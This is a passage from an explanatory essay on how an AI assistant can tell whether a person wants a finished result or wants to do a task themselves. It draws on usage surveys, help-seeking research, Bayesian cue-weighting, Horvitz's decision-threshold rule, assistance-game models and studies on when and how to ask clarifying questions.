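The choice of product makes a large difference too. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, a tool originally for programmers in which Claude can work for long periods by itself. Half of the chat conversations that produced a blog post or article took 13 or more rounds of back-and-forth. The typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction from a person, although the requests were similar. People who want to delegate may be drawn to Claude Code, but it also makes delegating easier for anyone who uses it.

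Wheeler and colleagues cite *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of conversations were unrelated to work. The main uses were practical guidance, information and help with writing. Someone who asks for guidance on repairing a bicycle may want to do the repair themselves, or may much prefer to have it done for them but know that a chatbot can't do it.

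### What a log leaves out

A log of requests cannot establish whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude", although Anthropic describes its two categories as showing this. Tom might work through ten drafts with an assistant because the first nine were dull. Sam might order a complete speech, read it to see how such speeches go, and then write his own. Software that sorted these conversations could easily count Tom as the one who wanted to take part. If Ruth never opened the assistant, no log would include her.

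Anthropic reports that more than 80% of the conversations in which Claude produced creative writing were for personal use, and that the most common kinds were fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. People have long written these things for the pleasure of writing them. Someone who asks for a story about a favourite character may want to read one, or may want to write one and need help getting started.

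Usage records also differ from what earlier research led people to expect. Anthropic summarises work by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, which started from earlier findings that people mostly keep consequential tasks for themselves, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. More than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved people delegating such tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). Conversely, Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude's use in the winter of 2024–25. Some of those occupations may be small, and some of their workers may not have been able to use an AI at work.

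Anthropic acknowledges that its records cover only what happens inside conversations, so it has to ask people about the rest. In the survey that accompanied the June report, about 9,700 regular users answered questions about AI and work, including what they hoped for in ten years from an economy shaped by AI. Over half hoped for something like working with AI on things that felt meaningful, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so some must have hoped for both. The respondents were frequent users and only 12% were women, so their hopes may not be typical.

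### A starting probability

A helper that knows only the task can use these results as a starting probability and revise it as soon as the person's words or behaviour provide better evidence. In all nine areas that Wheeler and colleagues studied, most people wanted the AI to do some of the task, but most did not want it to do everything. Even for mental health, only 31.8% of answers were "none", and even for communication, only 25.3% were "the entire amount". So the safest first guess for an everyday task is that the person wants to hand over part of it.

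The helper can adjust that guess for the kind of task, but only slightly, because people disagree so much about the same task. It should assume people are more likely to want the result when the task is scheduling, translating or routine paperwork, and more likely to want to keep the central part when the task is creative or emotional. With learning, it should expect people to hand over the preparation and keep the practice. The surveys don't give a percentage for people like Tom, Ruth or Sam, because the researchers asked how much people would hand over but only partly asked why.

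People who ask a helper for something also differ from people answering a survey. Wheeler and colleagues asked people about tasks whether or not they would ever have sought help with them, but someone who types a request has already decided to seek help. The helper should therefore be somewhat more willing to expect that the person wants to hand the work over, though Ruth might type a request too.

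The starting probability will need updating as AI improves. Much of the reluctance in these surveys was associated with distrust, and people who refuse help because an AI makes mistakes will have less reason to refuse once it makes fewer. Better AI won't weaken Ruth's reason for writing her own speech. If distrust fades, fewer people will turn down help, but those who still do will be more likely to want to do the task themselves.

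## Inferring the want from words and behaviour

An assistant can infer little from the kind of task about what a particular person wants from it, so most of the evidence has to come from the person. When a request arrives, the assistant has the person's words, anything they attached, and perhaps a deadline or a setting such as a course. Once it has offered some help, it can also see what the person edits and rejects. All of these cues are useful, but each can come from several wants.

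### What people say

The most direct cue is a statement such as "I want to write this myself". A helper should normally act on it, but it doesn't show why the person wants to. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), one programmer wanted to "write the rest myself because it's easy for me to verify". The goal was working code, so this programmer might gladly hand the work to an assistant whose code was just as easy to check. Ruth wouldn't hand over her speech on those terms. A request for help can mislead too, since someone who says "I'm hopeless at this, can you just do it?" may have lost confidence in a task they would love to do.

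The wording of a request is a weaker cue. "Write me a speech" sounds like a request for a result, while "how do I write a speech?" sounds like a request for help writing one. Usage researchers draw a similar distinction. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its title with an earlier one by Chatterji and colleagues, divides conversations into asking for information or advice, telling the model to do something, and expressing thoughts or feelings. How-to questions fell mostly into the first category, and programming, translation and drafting CVs mostly into the second.

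People don't choose their words that carefully, though. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes the examples "Make this sentence better" and "How do I make this sentence better?", each followed by a sentence to improve. The second student may have wanted advice or, like the first, a rewritten sentence.

### What comes with the request

A person who attaches a draft has already done some of the work and may want to continue, but they may also want someone else to finish it. According to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), almost a quarter of the use of Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, consists of editing text, and many of those users probably want a cleaner email. The lack of a draft doesn't show that a person wants the task done for them either, since Ruth may be writing her speech in a notebook.

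A deadline limits a person's time but doesn't necessarily change what they want, even though it suggests that they need a result soon. If the wedding is tomorrow, Tom wants a speech tonight. Sam still has to write his own, only faster, and a finished draft is no more use to him than it was a week ago. Having plenty of time also doesn't mean that a person wants to spend it on the task. Someone with all summer to do their tax return may still want it done for them.

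The setting can mislead as well. Most people taking a course may want to learn, but some want to finish quickly. In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) asked German students aged 14 and 15 what they hoped to get from an AI tutor during a maths lesson. The researchers had described the session as practice for an upcoming exam, yet 36.8% of the students included finishing as quickly as possible among their goals. Hobbies can also involve chores, as when the treasurer of a chess club asks for help with a letter about unpaid fees. The treasurer plays chess for pleasure but probably doesn't enjoy writing the letters.

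### What people do with the help they get

When people edit an assistant's work or take it over, it seems to be more often because something has gone wrong than because they want to do the task themselves. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) studied 12 professional designers working with an AI agent that built web pages on a shared canvas as they watched. The designers then viewed recordings and explained why they had stepped in. Across 255 rounds of work, they acted because the quality was poor in 15.29% of rounds and because the agent had misread the task in 10.59%. In another 9.80%, the work had reached a stage where the designer wanted to settle fine details. In 4.31%, the agent's half-finished work gave the designer a new idea.

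All of these interventions look much the same from outside, because the designer starts moving things on the canvas. But designers in an earlier round of the study expected an agent "to understand why they intervened". An agent that took every intervention as a wish to do the work would stop helping when it should have corrected a mistake. Watching the agent also often brought out wishes the designers hadn't considered before, so an edit can show what a person has just come to want.

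*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) found similar reasons in 400 sessions in which 20 people used an agent for tasks on websites. People stepped in to fix errors, to add a preference they hadn't mentioned (such as a brand of toothpaste), or to operate menus the agent couldn't handle. The paper also sorted the users into four styles. "Takeover" users stepped in seldom and late, but then tended to keep control and finish the task. The tasks were things like finding a cheap flight, and enjoyment was not among the reasons found for stepping in, so keeping control may not mean that these users wanted to do the task themselves.

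Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a person would step in, and people rated an agent that used these predictions as 36.8% more useful. An assistant can therefore improve by learning when people step in, even if it doesn't know why. But it can't work out from the timing alone whether to hand over the task or do it better.

Rejected suggestions are easy to overrate as a cue because people reject so many. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, cite an earlier study in which programmers rejected about 70% of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In their own data on 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company, the best predictors of acceptance included the software version and how often the programmer had accepted suggestions before. Some programmers complained that frequent suggestions broke their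 concentration. A single rejection is weak evidence of what someone wants if they reject nearly everything, but stronger evidence if they usually accept.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), human programmers rejected 56.3% of an AI reviewer's comments on their code. The researchers examined 17,500 of the rejected suggestions and judged 58.0% invalid. The other 42.0% were valid but didn't fit how the programmers worked. Both kinds of rejection concern the suggestion rather than who should do the work.

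### Executive and instrumental help-seeking

Many education researchers who study requests for help use a distinction associated with the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, who wrote about help-seeking in the 1980s. In executive help-seeking, a learner asks someone else to solve the problem. In instrumental help-seeking, the learner asks for just enough help, such as a hint or an explanation, to solve it alone. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) gives "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" as an example of an executive request.

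The distinction is between kinds of request, and different wants can lead to the same kind. A trainee asks for a hint because she wants the skill, while a crossword solver asks for one because he wants to keep solving. The novelist who wants to have built his own website will make repeated executive requests about faults he meets, yet still insist on building the site himself. Education researchers also tend to regard executive requests as a bad habit, which makes sense for exercises meant to teach but not for someone who just wants a finished tax return.

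Researchers now apply the distinction to messages that students send to AI tutors, often using a language model to sort them. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) gives such a model written instructions to look for students who make a real attempt before asking, and to separate those who ask why something is wrong from those who say "fix it for me". It treats the latter request as a sign that the student wants the result, but a student who understands the method and is tired of hunting for a missing bracket might send the same message.

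In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, a language model sorted the messages of 98 students. On average, 75.1% of a student's requests were instrumental and 24.9% executive. Before starting, the students chose their goals from a list of eight. Those who chose "just give me the final answers" made more executive requests than the others (46.4% of their requests, compared with 19.2%). Choosing to have concepts explained, check their understanding or see worked steps did not significantly predict the matching requests.

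Abdelghani and colleagues describe the one goal that did predict behaviour as the least socially desirable. Students in a classroom can more easily tell a researcher that they want to understand than admit that they want only the answers. In general, a helper can give more weight to a statement that the person had some reason not to make. The students had also chosen 4.66 of the eight goals on average, so most of their choices did little to distinguish one student from another.

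*Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), a larger analysis by the same three researchers, divided requests more finely. Of the requests made by 112 students, 28% were for a method, 26% for an explanation of a concept, 24% for an answer, and 22% for the tutor to check an answer. Stated goals matched actual requests 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. As sessions went on, students shifted from asking for explanations and methods to asking for answers and checks, so an assistant that decided in the first minute what a student wanted would often have been wrong by the end.

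The near-chance match may make the students look more inconsistent than they were, because even people found the requests hard to classify. Two trained coders agreed only moderately on the kind of help a message asked for (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). After the researchers tightened the definitions, the language model's labels agreed somewhat better with an expert's (0.65). The students also had to send at least six relevant messages before they could finish, so some may have asked for help they didn't want.

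A person may also need help and not ask for it. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) describes students who skip a question or write down any answer instead of asking for help, and students who fear that asking will hurt their self-esteem. Such a student may look like someone who wants to work alone, so a helper who stands back out of respect may leave them stuck.

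### Adding up the cues

No single cue settles the matter, so a helper has to combine them, which it can do with Bayes' rule. The helper starts with a probability that the person wants to do the task, called the prior. It then updates this probability for each cue by comparing how likely the cue would be if the person wanted to do the task with how likely it would be if they didn't. The figures that follow are made up for illustration.

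Suppose 100 people ask for help with a speech, and 20 of them want to write it themselves, a prior of 0.2. Of those 20, 60% attach an attempt, which makes 12 people. Of the other 80, only 15% attach one, but that also makes 12 people. Among those who attach an attempt, then, half want to do the writing:

P(wants to do it | attempt) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

Now suppose the assistant offers each of these 24 people a completed speech. People who want to write their own reject it half the time, and the others reject it 10% of the time. The new calculation starts from 0.5:

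P(wants to do it | attempt and rejection) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

After two cues, the helper has gone from thinking that the person probably wants a result to being fairly confident that they want to write. The effect of each cue depends on the ratio between its two likelihoods, which is 4 for the attempt and 5 for the rejection. A cue that is common among people with either want has a ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the helper's mind.

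The second ratio is too high if people reject most suggestions anyway, as the programmers using Copilot did. If 90% of those who want to write reject the speech, and so do 70% of those who don't, the ratio is about 1.3 and the probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.56. An assistant that used the first pair of figures where the second pair was true would too often conclude that people wanted to do things themselves.

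The calculation also assumes that, among people who want the same thing, those who attach a draft are no more or less likely to reject the completed speech. That may be false, because people who attach a draft often have firm ideas about style and may reject the assistant's version for that reason. If 30% of the people who attached a draft but only wanted a result rejected the completed speech, instead of 10%, the final probability would be 0.63. Ten rejections in a row can also have a single cause, so a helper shouldn't count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

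### When refusing help is only distrust

A person's reasons for refusing help can be written as a simple inequality. Let *v* be how much the person values quality, and let *q_A* and *q_H* be the quality they expect from the assistant and from themselves. Let *c* be what the effort of doing the task costs them, and *w* the value they put on doing it themselves. Handing the task over is then worth *v* × *q_A* to them, and doing it is worth *v* × *q_H* − *c* + *w*. They will refuse to hand it over when doing it is worth at least as much, which means when

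*w* ≥ *c* + *v*(*q_A* − *q_H*)

Suppose someone with *v* = 10 and *c* = 1 rates their own work at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they expect 0.9 from the assistant, the right-hand side is 3, so they will refuse only if they care a good deal about doing the task. If they expect 0.5, the right-hand side is −1, so they will refuse even if they have no wish to do the work (*w* = 0). A helper who sees only the refusal can't tell these two cases apart.

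The inequality depends on the quality a person expects, which may differ from the quality they would get. In the experiments reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were much more likely to hand decisions to it, which fits the link between trust and desired automation that Wheeler and colleagues found. The participants also changed their beliefs about the AI only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. So people may keep refusing to delegate a task for some time after an assistant has become good at it, and meanwhile they will look more attached to doing it themselves than they are.

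*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) shows that the same refusal can have many motives. In the survey, 210 scientists who write code explained in their own words why they didn't use AI tools for it, some giving more than one reason.

| Reason | Number of the 210 answers |
|---|---|
| Wanting to develop or keep their own skills | 45 |
| Ethical objections to AI or the companies behind it | 45 |
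| Not enough need for the tools | 42 |
| The tools save no time | 41 |
| The tools make mistakes | 40 |
| Enjoying writing code | 9 |

Only 9 of the 210 mentioned enjoyment, and five times as many mentioned their skills. An assistant that took a scientist's refusal as a sign that they loved programming would usually have been wrong. The sample was not random. The scientists answered in the summer of 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since then, so complaints about mistakes and wasted time should now be rarer.

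Some of these reasons don't fit neatly into the inequality. An ethical objection counts against handing over the task however good the result, and so does the trouble of explaining the task and checking the outcome. Even *w* covers several wants. Ruth, Sam and the woman practising for her new job all put a high value on doing the writing themselves, and their refusals would look alike.

A refusal is more informative when distrust cannot explain it. Under Nozick's condition, the result would be exactly what the person would have made, so *q_A* equals *q_H* and the inequality reduces to *w* ≥ *c*. An assistant can look for real cases that come close. If someone praises a draft as better than anything they could write and still won't use it, they probably have some reason to do the writing themselves. The same is probably true of someone who turns down the solution to a crossword, since a better-quality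 solution is of no use to anyone.

When no helper is available, doing a task is even weaker evidence of wanting to do it oneself than refusing to hand it over. The person must either do the task or go without the result, and will do it whenever *v* × *q_H* + *w* is at least *c*. If the result alone is worth the effort, the person will do the task even when *w* is zero, so the choice is no evidence about *w*. Someone who has cooked dinner every night for thirty years may love cooking, or may never have had anyone else to do it. An assistant that learns from what people did before they had an assistant could wrongly infer that they wanted to do those tasks themselves.

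### Helpers in mathematical models

Computer scientists have built mathematical models of a helper that must work out what a person wants. In one, from *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), a person picks a goal, such as cooking a certain dish or opening a certain folder, from a known list. The assistant can see everything except the goal. Each time the person acts, the assistant multiplies each goal's probability by how likely someone with that goal would be to take that action, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the same rule as in the speech example. The assistant then takes whatever action it expects to help most, which may be to do nothing.

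Fern and colleagues tested the model on 12 graduate students, who moved through a grid of rooms to fetch things such as wood or gold. Every room had four doors, and the assistant tried to open the one the student would need next. This roughly halved the actions the students needed, while opening doors at random would have saved about a quarter. Some students kept to a fixed path whichever doors the assistant opened, and in a survey afterwards, students said they liked that the system tolerated roundabout routes.

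A simpler version of the model leaves out people who would rather open their own doors. In it, the person always accepts help that suits their goal, and the assistant scores a point each time they do. A refusal can therefore mean only that the assistant has guessed the wrong goal. Fern and colleagues prove that, under one strategy, each refusal at least halves the total starting probability of the remaining goals, so the assistant narrows them down quickly. If Ruth refused a sentence offered by an assistant built this way, it would conclude that she wanted a different sentence and offer her another.

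*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) developed the more general model that researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn. The reward is *R*(*s*, *a^H*, *a^R*; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *a^H* and *a^R* are the human's and the robot's actions, and *θ* stands for what the human wants.

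That formula includes the human's own action, so a game can represent a person's wish to do the task themselves. The examples researchers choose usually leave this wish out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a human who wants paperclips and staples in a proportion the robot has to learn. If *θ* is 0.7, each paperclip adds 0.7 to the reward and each staple adds 0.3, whoever makes them. The human can make two items, while the robot can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind, so the robot ends up making nearly everything. This result is ideal for someone who just needs the supplies, but not for someone who enjoys making them.

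In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a much larger problem, building houses in Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible designs. The reward depends on how many blocks must still be placed or removed to match the design, and a correctly placed block is worth one point whoever placed it. In simulations, a model of a human player working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 70.8% of the design. With the assistant, it took 158 such actions and the pair completed 79.8%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it almost as helpful as an expert human.

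By that measure, the best assistant leaves the player with the least building to do. Many people play Minecraft because they enjoy building, and they may want to take the actions the assistant saves them. The players in the study were copying houses from a collection, which may explain why they welcomed so much help. In the running example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the hidden goal is again a shape for the human and robot to build from blocks.

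If the reward depends only on the finished state, the assistant can never learn that a person wants to do the task. It considers many possible designs for the house but assigns zero probability to the player wanting to build it, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. It has to interpret everything the player does as a clue to the design or as a mistake. A player who tears down a good wall that the assistant built, in order to rebuild it by hand, will look like someone who wanted no wall there.

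The models could include this. For Ruth, the reward could rise whenever she does some of the writing. For Sam, the state could record who wrote the speech, so that the same words would be worth more if he wrote them. An assistant using such a model could consider that a person wants to do the task themselves, though the inequality above would still apply, because distrust could explain many of the same refusals.

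People may also change their behaviour once they know how an assistant interprets it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the robot's beliefs affect the human's choices because the robot acts on them. Someone who learns that attaching a draft brings advice instead of a finished text may leave the draft out next time. A missing draft then no longer suggests that they haven't started.

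### Learning how a person likes to work

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more evidence of what a person wants. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026), a test published in November, measures whether models can apply what a person revealed in one conversation to a different task. In one case, a user corrected an analysis in April because it focused on market shares, when the user wanted to know who used the product and how. Six weeks later, the user asked about another product without repeating the correction. The test contains 66 such cases, all from three months of conversations by two people, one of whom co-wrote the paper.

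When three models saw the earlier conversation, their answers fitted the user's standards better by 0.204 points on a scale from 0 to 2. When they worked from a short summary of the preference, the gain was 0.244. But the share of answers containing fabricated evidence also rose, from 5.8% to 10.1% with the conversation and 10.4% with the summary. In Yang and Liu's examples, a model that had learned that the user liked specific evidence supplied it without any support. One of the three models, GPT-4o, showed no such increase. The study had only two users, so its results can't show how well this would work for people in general.

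In *PrefIx* (February 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of preferences on simulated users. They defined 31 settings for 14 features of an assistant's behaviour, including how often it asks for confirmation, how much it explains, and whether it waits for permission before acting. A language model played each user and was told to show its preference through its behaviour without stating it. Assistants that could infer the preference from an earlier conversation scored 7.6% higher on user experience and 18.5% higher on fitting the preference. Language models also gave the scores, which agreed moderately to strongly with those of five human volunteers on a small sample.

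Both tests cover how an assistant should work, but not whether the user would rather do the work. The closest setting in PrefIx separates users who want the assistant to go ahead from users who want it to wait for approval, but the assistant carries out the task in both cases. An assistant could learn that Ruth likes short answers, few interruptions and a chance to approve each step, and still write the whole speech, with her approval at each step.

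## When the evidence is unclear: asking, or giving help that suits either want

After weighing someone's words and behaviour, an assistant may still not know whether they want a result or want to do the task themselves. It can finish the task, coach the person, or ask which they would prefer. The best choice depends on how likely each want is, how bad each wrong guess would be, and how much a question would bother the person.

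### Horvitz's rule

A widely used rule for choices like this comes from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that estimated from the text of each email the user opened how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

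To choose, it compared the expected utility of each option, which is the average of the option's possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the user wants an appointment with probability *P*. Acting is then worth

*P* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *P*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

where *u* is the value of each outcome to the user. Doing nothing has a matching formula. Setting the two equal gives the probability above which the program should act:

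*P\** = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Here *B* is how much better off the user is when the program does a wanted job instead of nothing, and *L* is how much worse off they are when it does an unwanted one. If an unwanted calendar window does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when *P* is above 0.75. The threshold is higher for people deep in other work, who lose more from an unwanted window, and lower for people in a hurry, who lose more if nothing happens.

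An assistant can ask instead of acting or doing nothing. A needless question usually annoys people less than a needless action, but asking is slower than doing what they want. Asking therefore tends to be best when the person is moderately likely to want the action, with one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. LookOut's users could set both thresholds.

LookOut estimated whether the user wanted a meeting in the calendar, but not who should put it there. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as an example of when to offer help. A user who liked filling in her own calendar would therefore have trained the program to do it for her.

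### The speech as a worked example

The same rule can handle a request for help with a speech if *p* is the probability that the person wants to write it themselves, estimated from cues such as an attached draft. The payoffs below are invented.

| What the assistant does | Person wants the result | Person wants to do it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the speech | 10 | −10 | 10 − 20*p* |
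| Coaches the person | 2 | 10 | 2 + 8*p* |
| Asks, at a cost of *c*, then gives the right help | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* |

Coaching helps Tom a little, but much less than a finished speech would. For Ruth, a finished speech is worse than no help. The table leaves out the option of doing nothing because the person has asked for help.

If the assistant cannot ask, completing and coaching are equally good when 10 − 20*p* = 2 + 8*p*, which gives *p* = 8/28, or about 0.29. Above that, it should coach, even at *p* = 0.4, when the person probably wants a finished speech. This is because wrongly completing scores 20 points less than the right help, while wrongly coaching scores only 8 points less.

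If asking a question deducts 1 point, it is the best choice whenever *p* is between 0.05 and 0.875. If it deducts 4 points, that range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.5. If it deducts more than about 5.7, asking is never best, because even when the other two options are equally good, each is worth about 4.3, which is more than asking is worth.

In the earlier example, *p* rose from 0.2 to 0.5 with an attached attempt, then to 0.83 with a rejected speech. If asking a question loses 2 points, asking is best when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.75, so the assistant should ask at 0.2 or 0.5 and coach without asking at 0.83.

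These figures assume that people always answer correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, perhaps because the person has never written a speech and misjudges whether they would enjoy it, the range in which a question with a 1-point penalty is worth asking narrows to between about 0.10 and 0.67. When the assistant is already fairly sure, an unreliable answer isn't worth even a small interruption.

Researchers have recently adapted this reasoning to language models, which can choose among many possible questions. In *Value of Information* (2026), an assistant estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer to each question, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or none if no question's benefit exceeds the penalty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also accounts for whether the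 user can correct the assistant afterwards. Its method achieved more of what users wanted than the alternatives tested, and with fewer questions.

### Reversible offers

The payoffs depend heavily on whether the person can undo the help. Ruth can delete an unwanted draft, so a payoff of −10 may be too low. If an unwanted draft did her no harm, the payoff would be 0, and the assistant could complete the speech whenever *p* was below 0.44. A crossword solver can't undo seeing the solution, so the payoff for spoiling the puzzle might be −30. The assistant should then give the solution unprompted only when *p* is below 0.17.

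An assistant can't take back an answer once it has given it, which is a reason to begin with a hint and keep the full answer one click away. This offer might be worth 9 to someone who wants the answer, since they only have to click, and 9.5 to someone who wants to solve the puzzle, since they only have to ignore a button. With the other payoffs as in the table, the offer beats completing the task when *p* is above about 0.05, and beats coaching alone when *p* is below about 0.93. It also does slightly better than asking a question that lowers the payoff by 1 point, since people can show what they want by clicking or not clicking.

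Some people who want to solve the puzzle may also be tempted to click the button and then regret it, which would lower their payoff from 9.5 to −10. If more than about one in 40 of them do this, asking a plain question becomes the better choice, even though it lowers the payoff by 1 point, provided they answer it according to what they really want. If one in five do, coaching alone is better than the offer when *p* is above about 0.61.

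This temptation is well known in education. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites earlier research in which students kept requesting hints until the answer appeared. Some may only have wanted the answer, but others may have meant to work the problem out themselves and given in.

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested offering more help in steps. As people wrote, a small tag sometimes appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Clicking it opened a suggestion, usually phrased as a question. Writers could also click "Help Me Write" to let the assistant change the text, and could accept or undo the change.

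Sixteen employees of a software company used the system for a week and received 1,100 offers. They ignored 58%, read 20% without asking the assistant to write anything, and let it write in response to the other 22%. They ignored 64% of the offers made after a pause in typing, since a pause can mean that someone is either stuck or thinking. When they had selected a piece of text, which showed the assistant what they might want help with, they let it write 54% of the time.

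One participant thought it could be better not to show the writing button every time, because "we are prone to just maybe always click it". All the participants used AI for writing at least once a week, but people who prefer to write without it may find even a fading tag unwelcome.

The assistant also has to keep the solution out of sight for the offer to stay reversible. In an ordinary chat reply, a person can easily read a solution by accident if it appears under a hint, so it is safer to offer to send it in the next message.

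When the assistant can't hide part of its help, it can follow Horvitz's recommendation for systems that are unsure, which is "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it showed the user the whole week. For a wedding speech, an assistant could suggest a few things the guests might like to hear about. Tom would be closer to a speech, and Ruth would still have the writing to do.

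### When to interrupt

How disruptive a question or an offer is depends on when it arrives. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) gave ten people an AI helper for a puzzle game that teaches programming. By default, it offered advice every time a player made a new link on the board. Four players complained about the interruptions, and one said the helper was "telling me the answer before I asked it". At least five minimised or abandoned it. Several who disliked the interruptions still valued its explanations when they had asked for them. Li and colleagues recommend that helpers in games wait for the player to ask.

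People may welcome unprompted help more if they have agreed to it beforehand. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles, with a bonus for solving them quickly and with little help. One group pressed a button when they wanted the AI to move some pieces. Before each puzzle, a second group chose how long they would have to be idle before the AI stepped in. The third group had no help.

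All three groups made similar progress. The second group rated the AI as more helpful than the first did, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. In the group without help, 15 of the 22 people said they would have liked small nudges. A single rule for when to step in would not have suited both the person who wanted few hints because they "take away the satisfaction" and the person who would have handed over the whole puzzle when stuck.

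Frequent offers can also change what people do. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier study of 24 programmers in which unprompted suggestions raised efficiency by 17% when they came at natural pauses, such as after the programmer finished a function. When suggestions came too often, some programmers began to wait for the AI instead of trying the problem themselves. An assistant could mistake this waiting for a wish to hand the work over, even though its own frequent suggestions had caused it.

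On a long job, an assistant can also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a mid-job question as a trade-off between the disruption it causes and the value of knowing more before acting. A question about the colour of a website can wait until there is a page to look at. But the assistant needs to ask the retired engineer whether he wants to build the site himself before it starts, because building it for him would take away his winter project.

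### Wording the question

A good question gets different answers from people who want different things. Tom, Ruth and Sam would all say yes to "Would you like help?" and to "Do you want it to be a good speech?" Describing the kinds of help on offer is more useful: "I can draft the whole speech, or ask you questions while you write it. Which would you prefer?" Tom would choose the draft and Ruth the questions. Sam would probably choose the questions too, but might add that he wants to get through them quickly.

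The wording should also make either answer easy to give. "Do you want to learn this, or do you just want the answer?" makes wanting the answer sound lazy, so people may not admit to it. A question that presents the finished draft as the normal choice pushes people away from writing it themselves.

Some people would rather get help than be asked whether they need it. *ProAgent* (2025) tested an assistant that offers help in daily life without being asked. Participants in its user study found some rival systems less useful because those systems often asked whether the person needed help instead of providing useful information. An assistant can avoid this by including some help with its question, as long as the help suits both someone who wants the outcome and someone who wants to do the task themselves. It might ask Ruth what her brother was like as a boy, and add that it can draft the whole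 speech if she prefers.

Wording suggestions as questions has a similar advantage. One writer studied by Zhang and colleagues said questions gave "the impression that I have still everything under control". But another pointed out that a question was no help if she had missed something because she didn't know about it, and that the assistant would then have to tell her.

If the user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a while, longer if the user seemed likely to want its help, and then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A chat assistant that gets no answer could give a first hint or a few suggestions and mention that it can do more.

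### Asking once and remembering

An answer is worth more if it applies to many tasks. Suppose *p* is 0.9 for a person who often asks for help with crosswords. Coaching is then worth 9.2 points on average, so knowing for certain what they want would add only 0.8 points per crossword. If asking loses 4 points, it isn't worthwhile for one crossword, but it is for ten, because the answer would add 8 points in total.

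This calculation assumes that the answer stays true and that the assistant doesn't apply it too widely. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people set up 54 AI "partners", specifying what each should help with and when it should step in. They used 35 of them in only one writing session. Different pieces of writing seem to have needed different help, although the study lasted only a week. An assistant should therefore remember "hints only for crosswords" rather than "this person likes to do things themselves". It should also show people what it remembers, so they can change it without waiting to be asked again.

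### Empowerment

Some researchers have tried to avoid guessing what people want. Their assistants try to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. It uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*A*; *S′*) = *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*)

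*A* is what the person does and *S′* is the resulting state of the world. *H*(*S′*) is the uncertainty about that result, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. Empowerment is the highest value of *I* across all possible ways of choosing actions. Someone with four buttons that each reliably produce a different result has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four buttons do the same thing, the person's empowerment is zero.

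Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used the idea to help real people. They describe someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or clear a path and let them walk. An assistant that increases empowerment clears the path, because the person can then go wherever they like.

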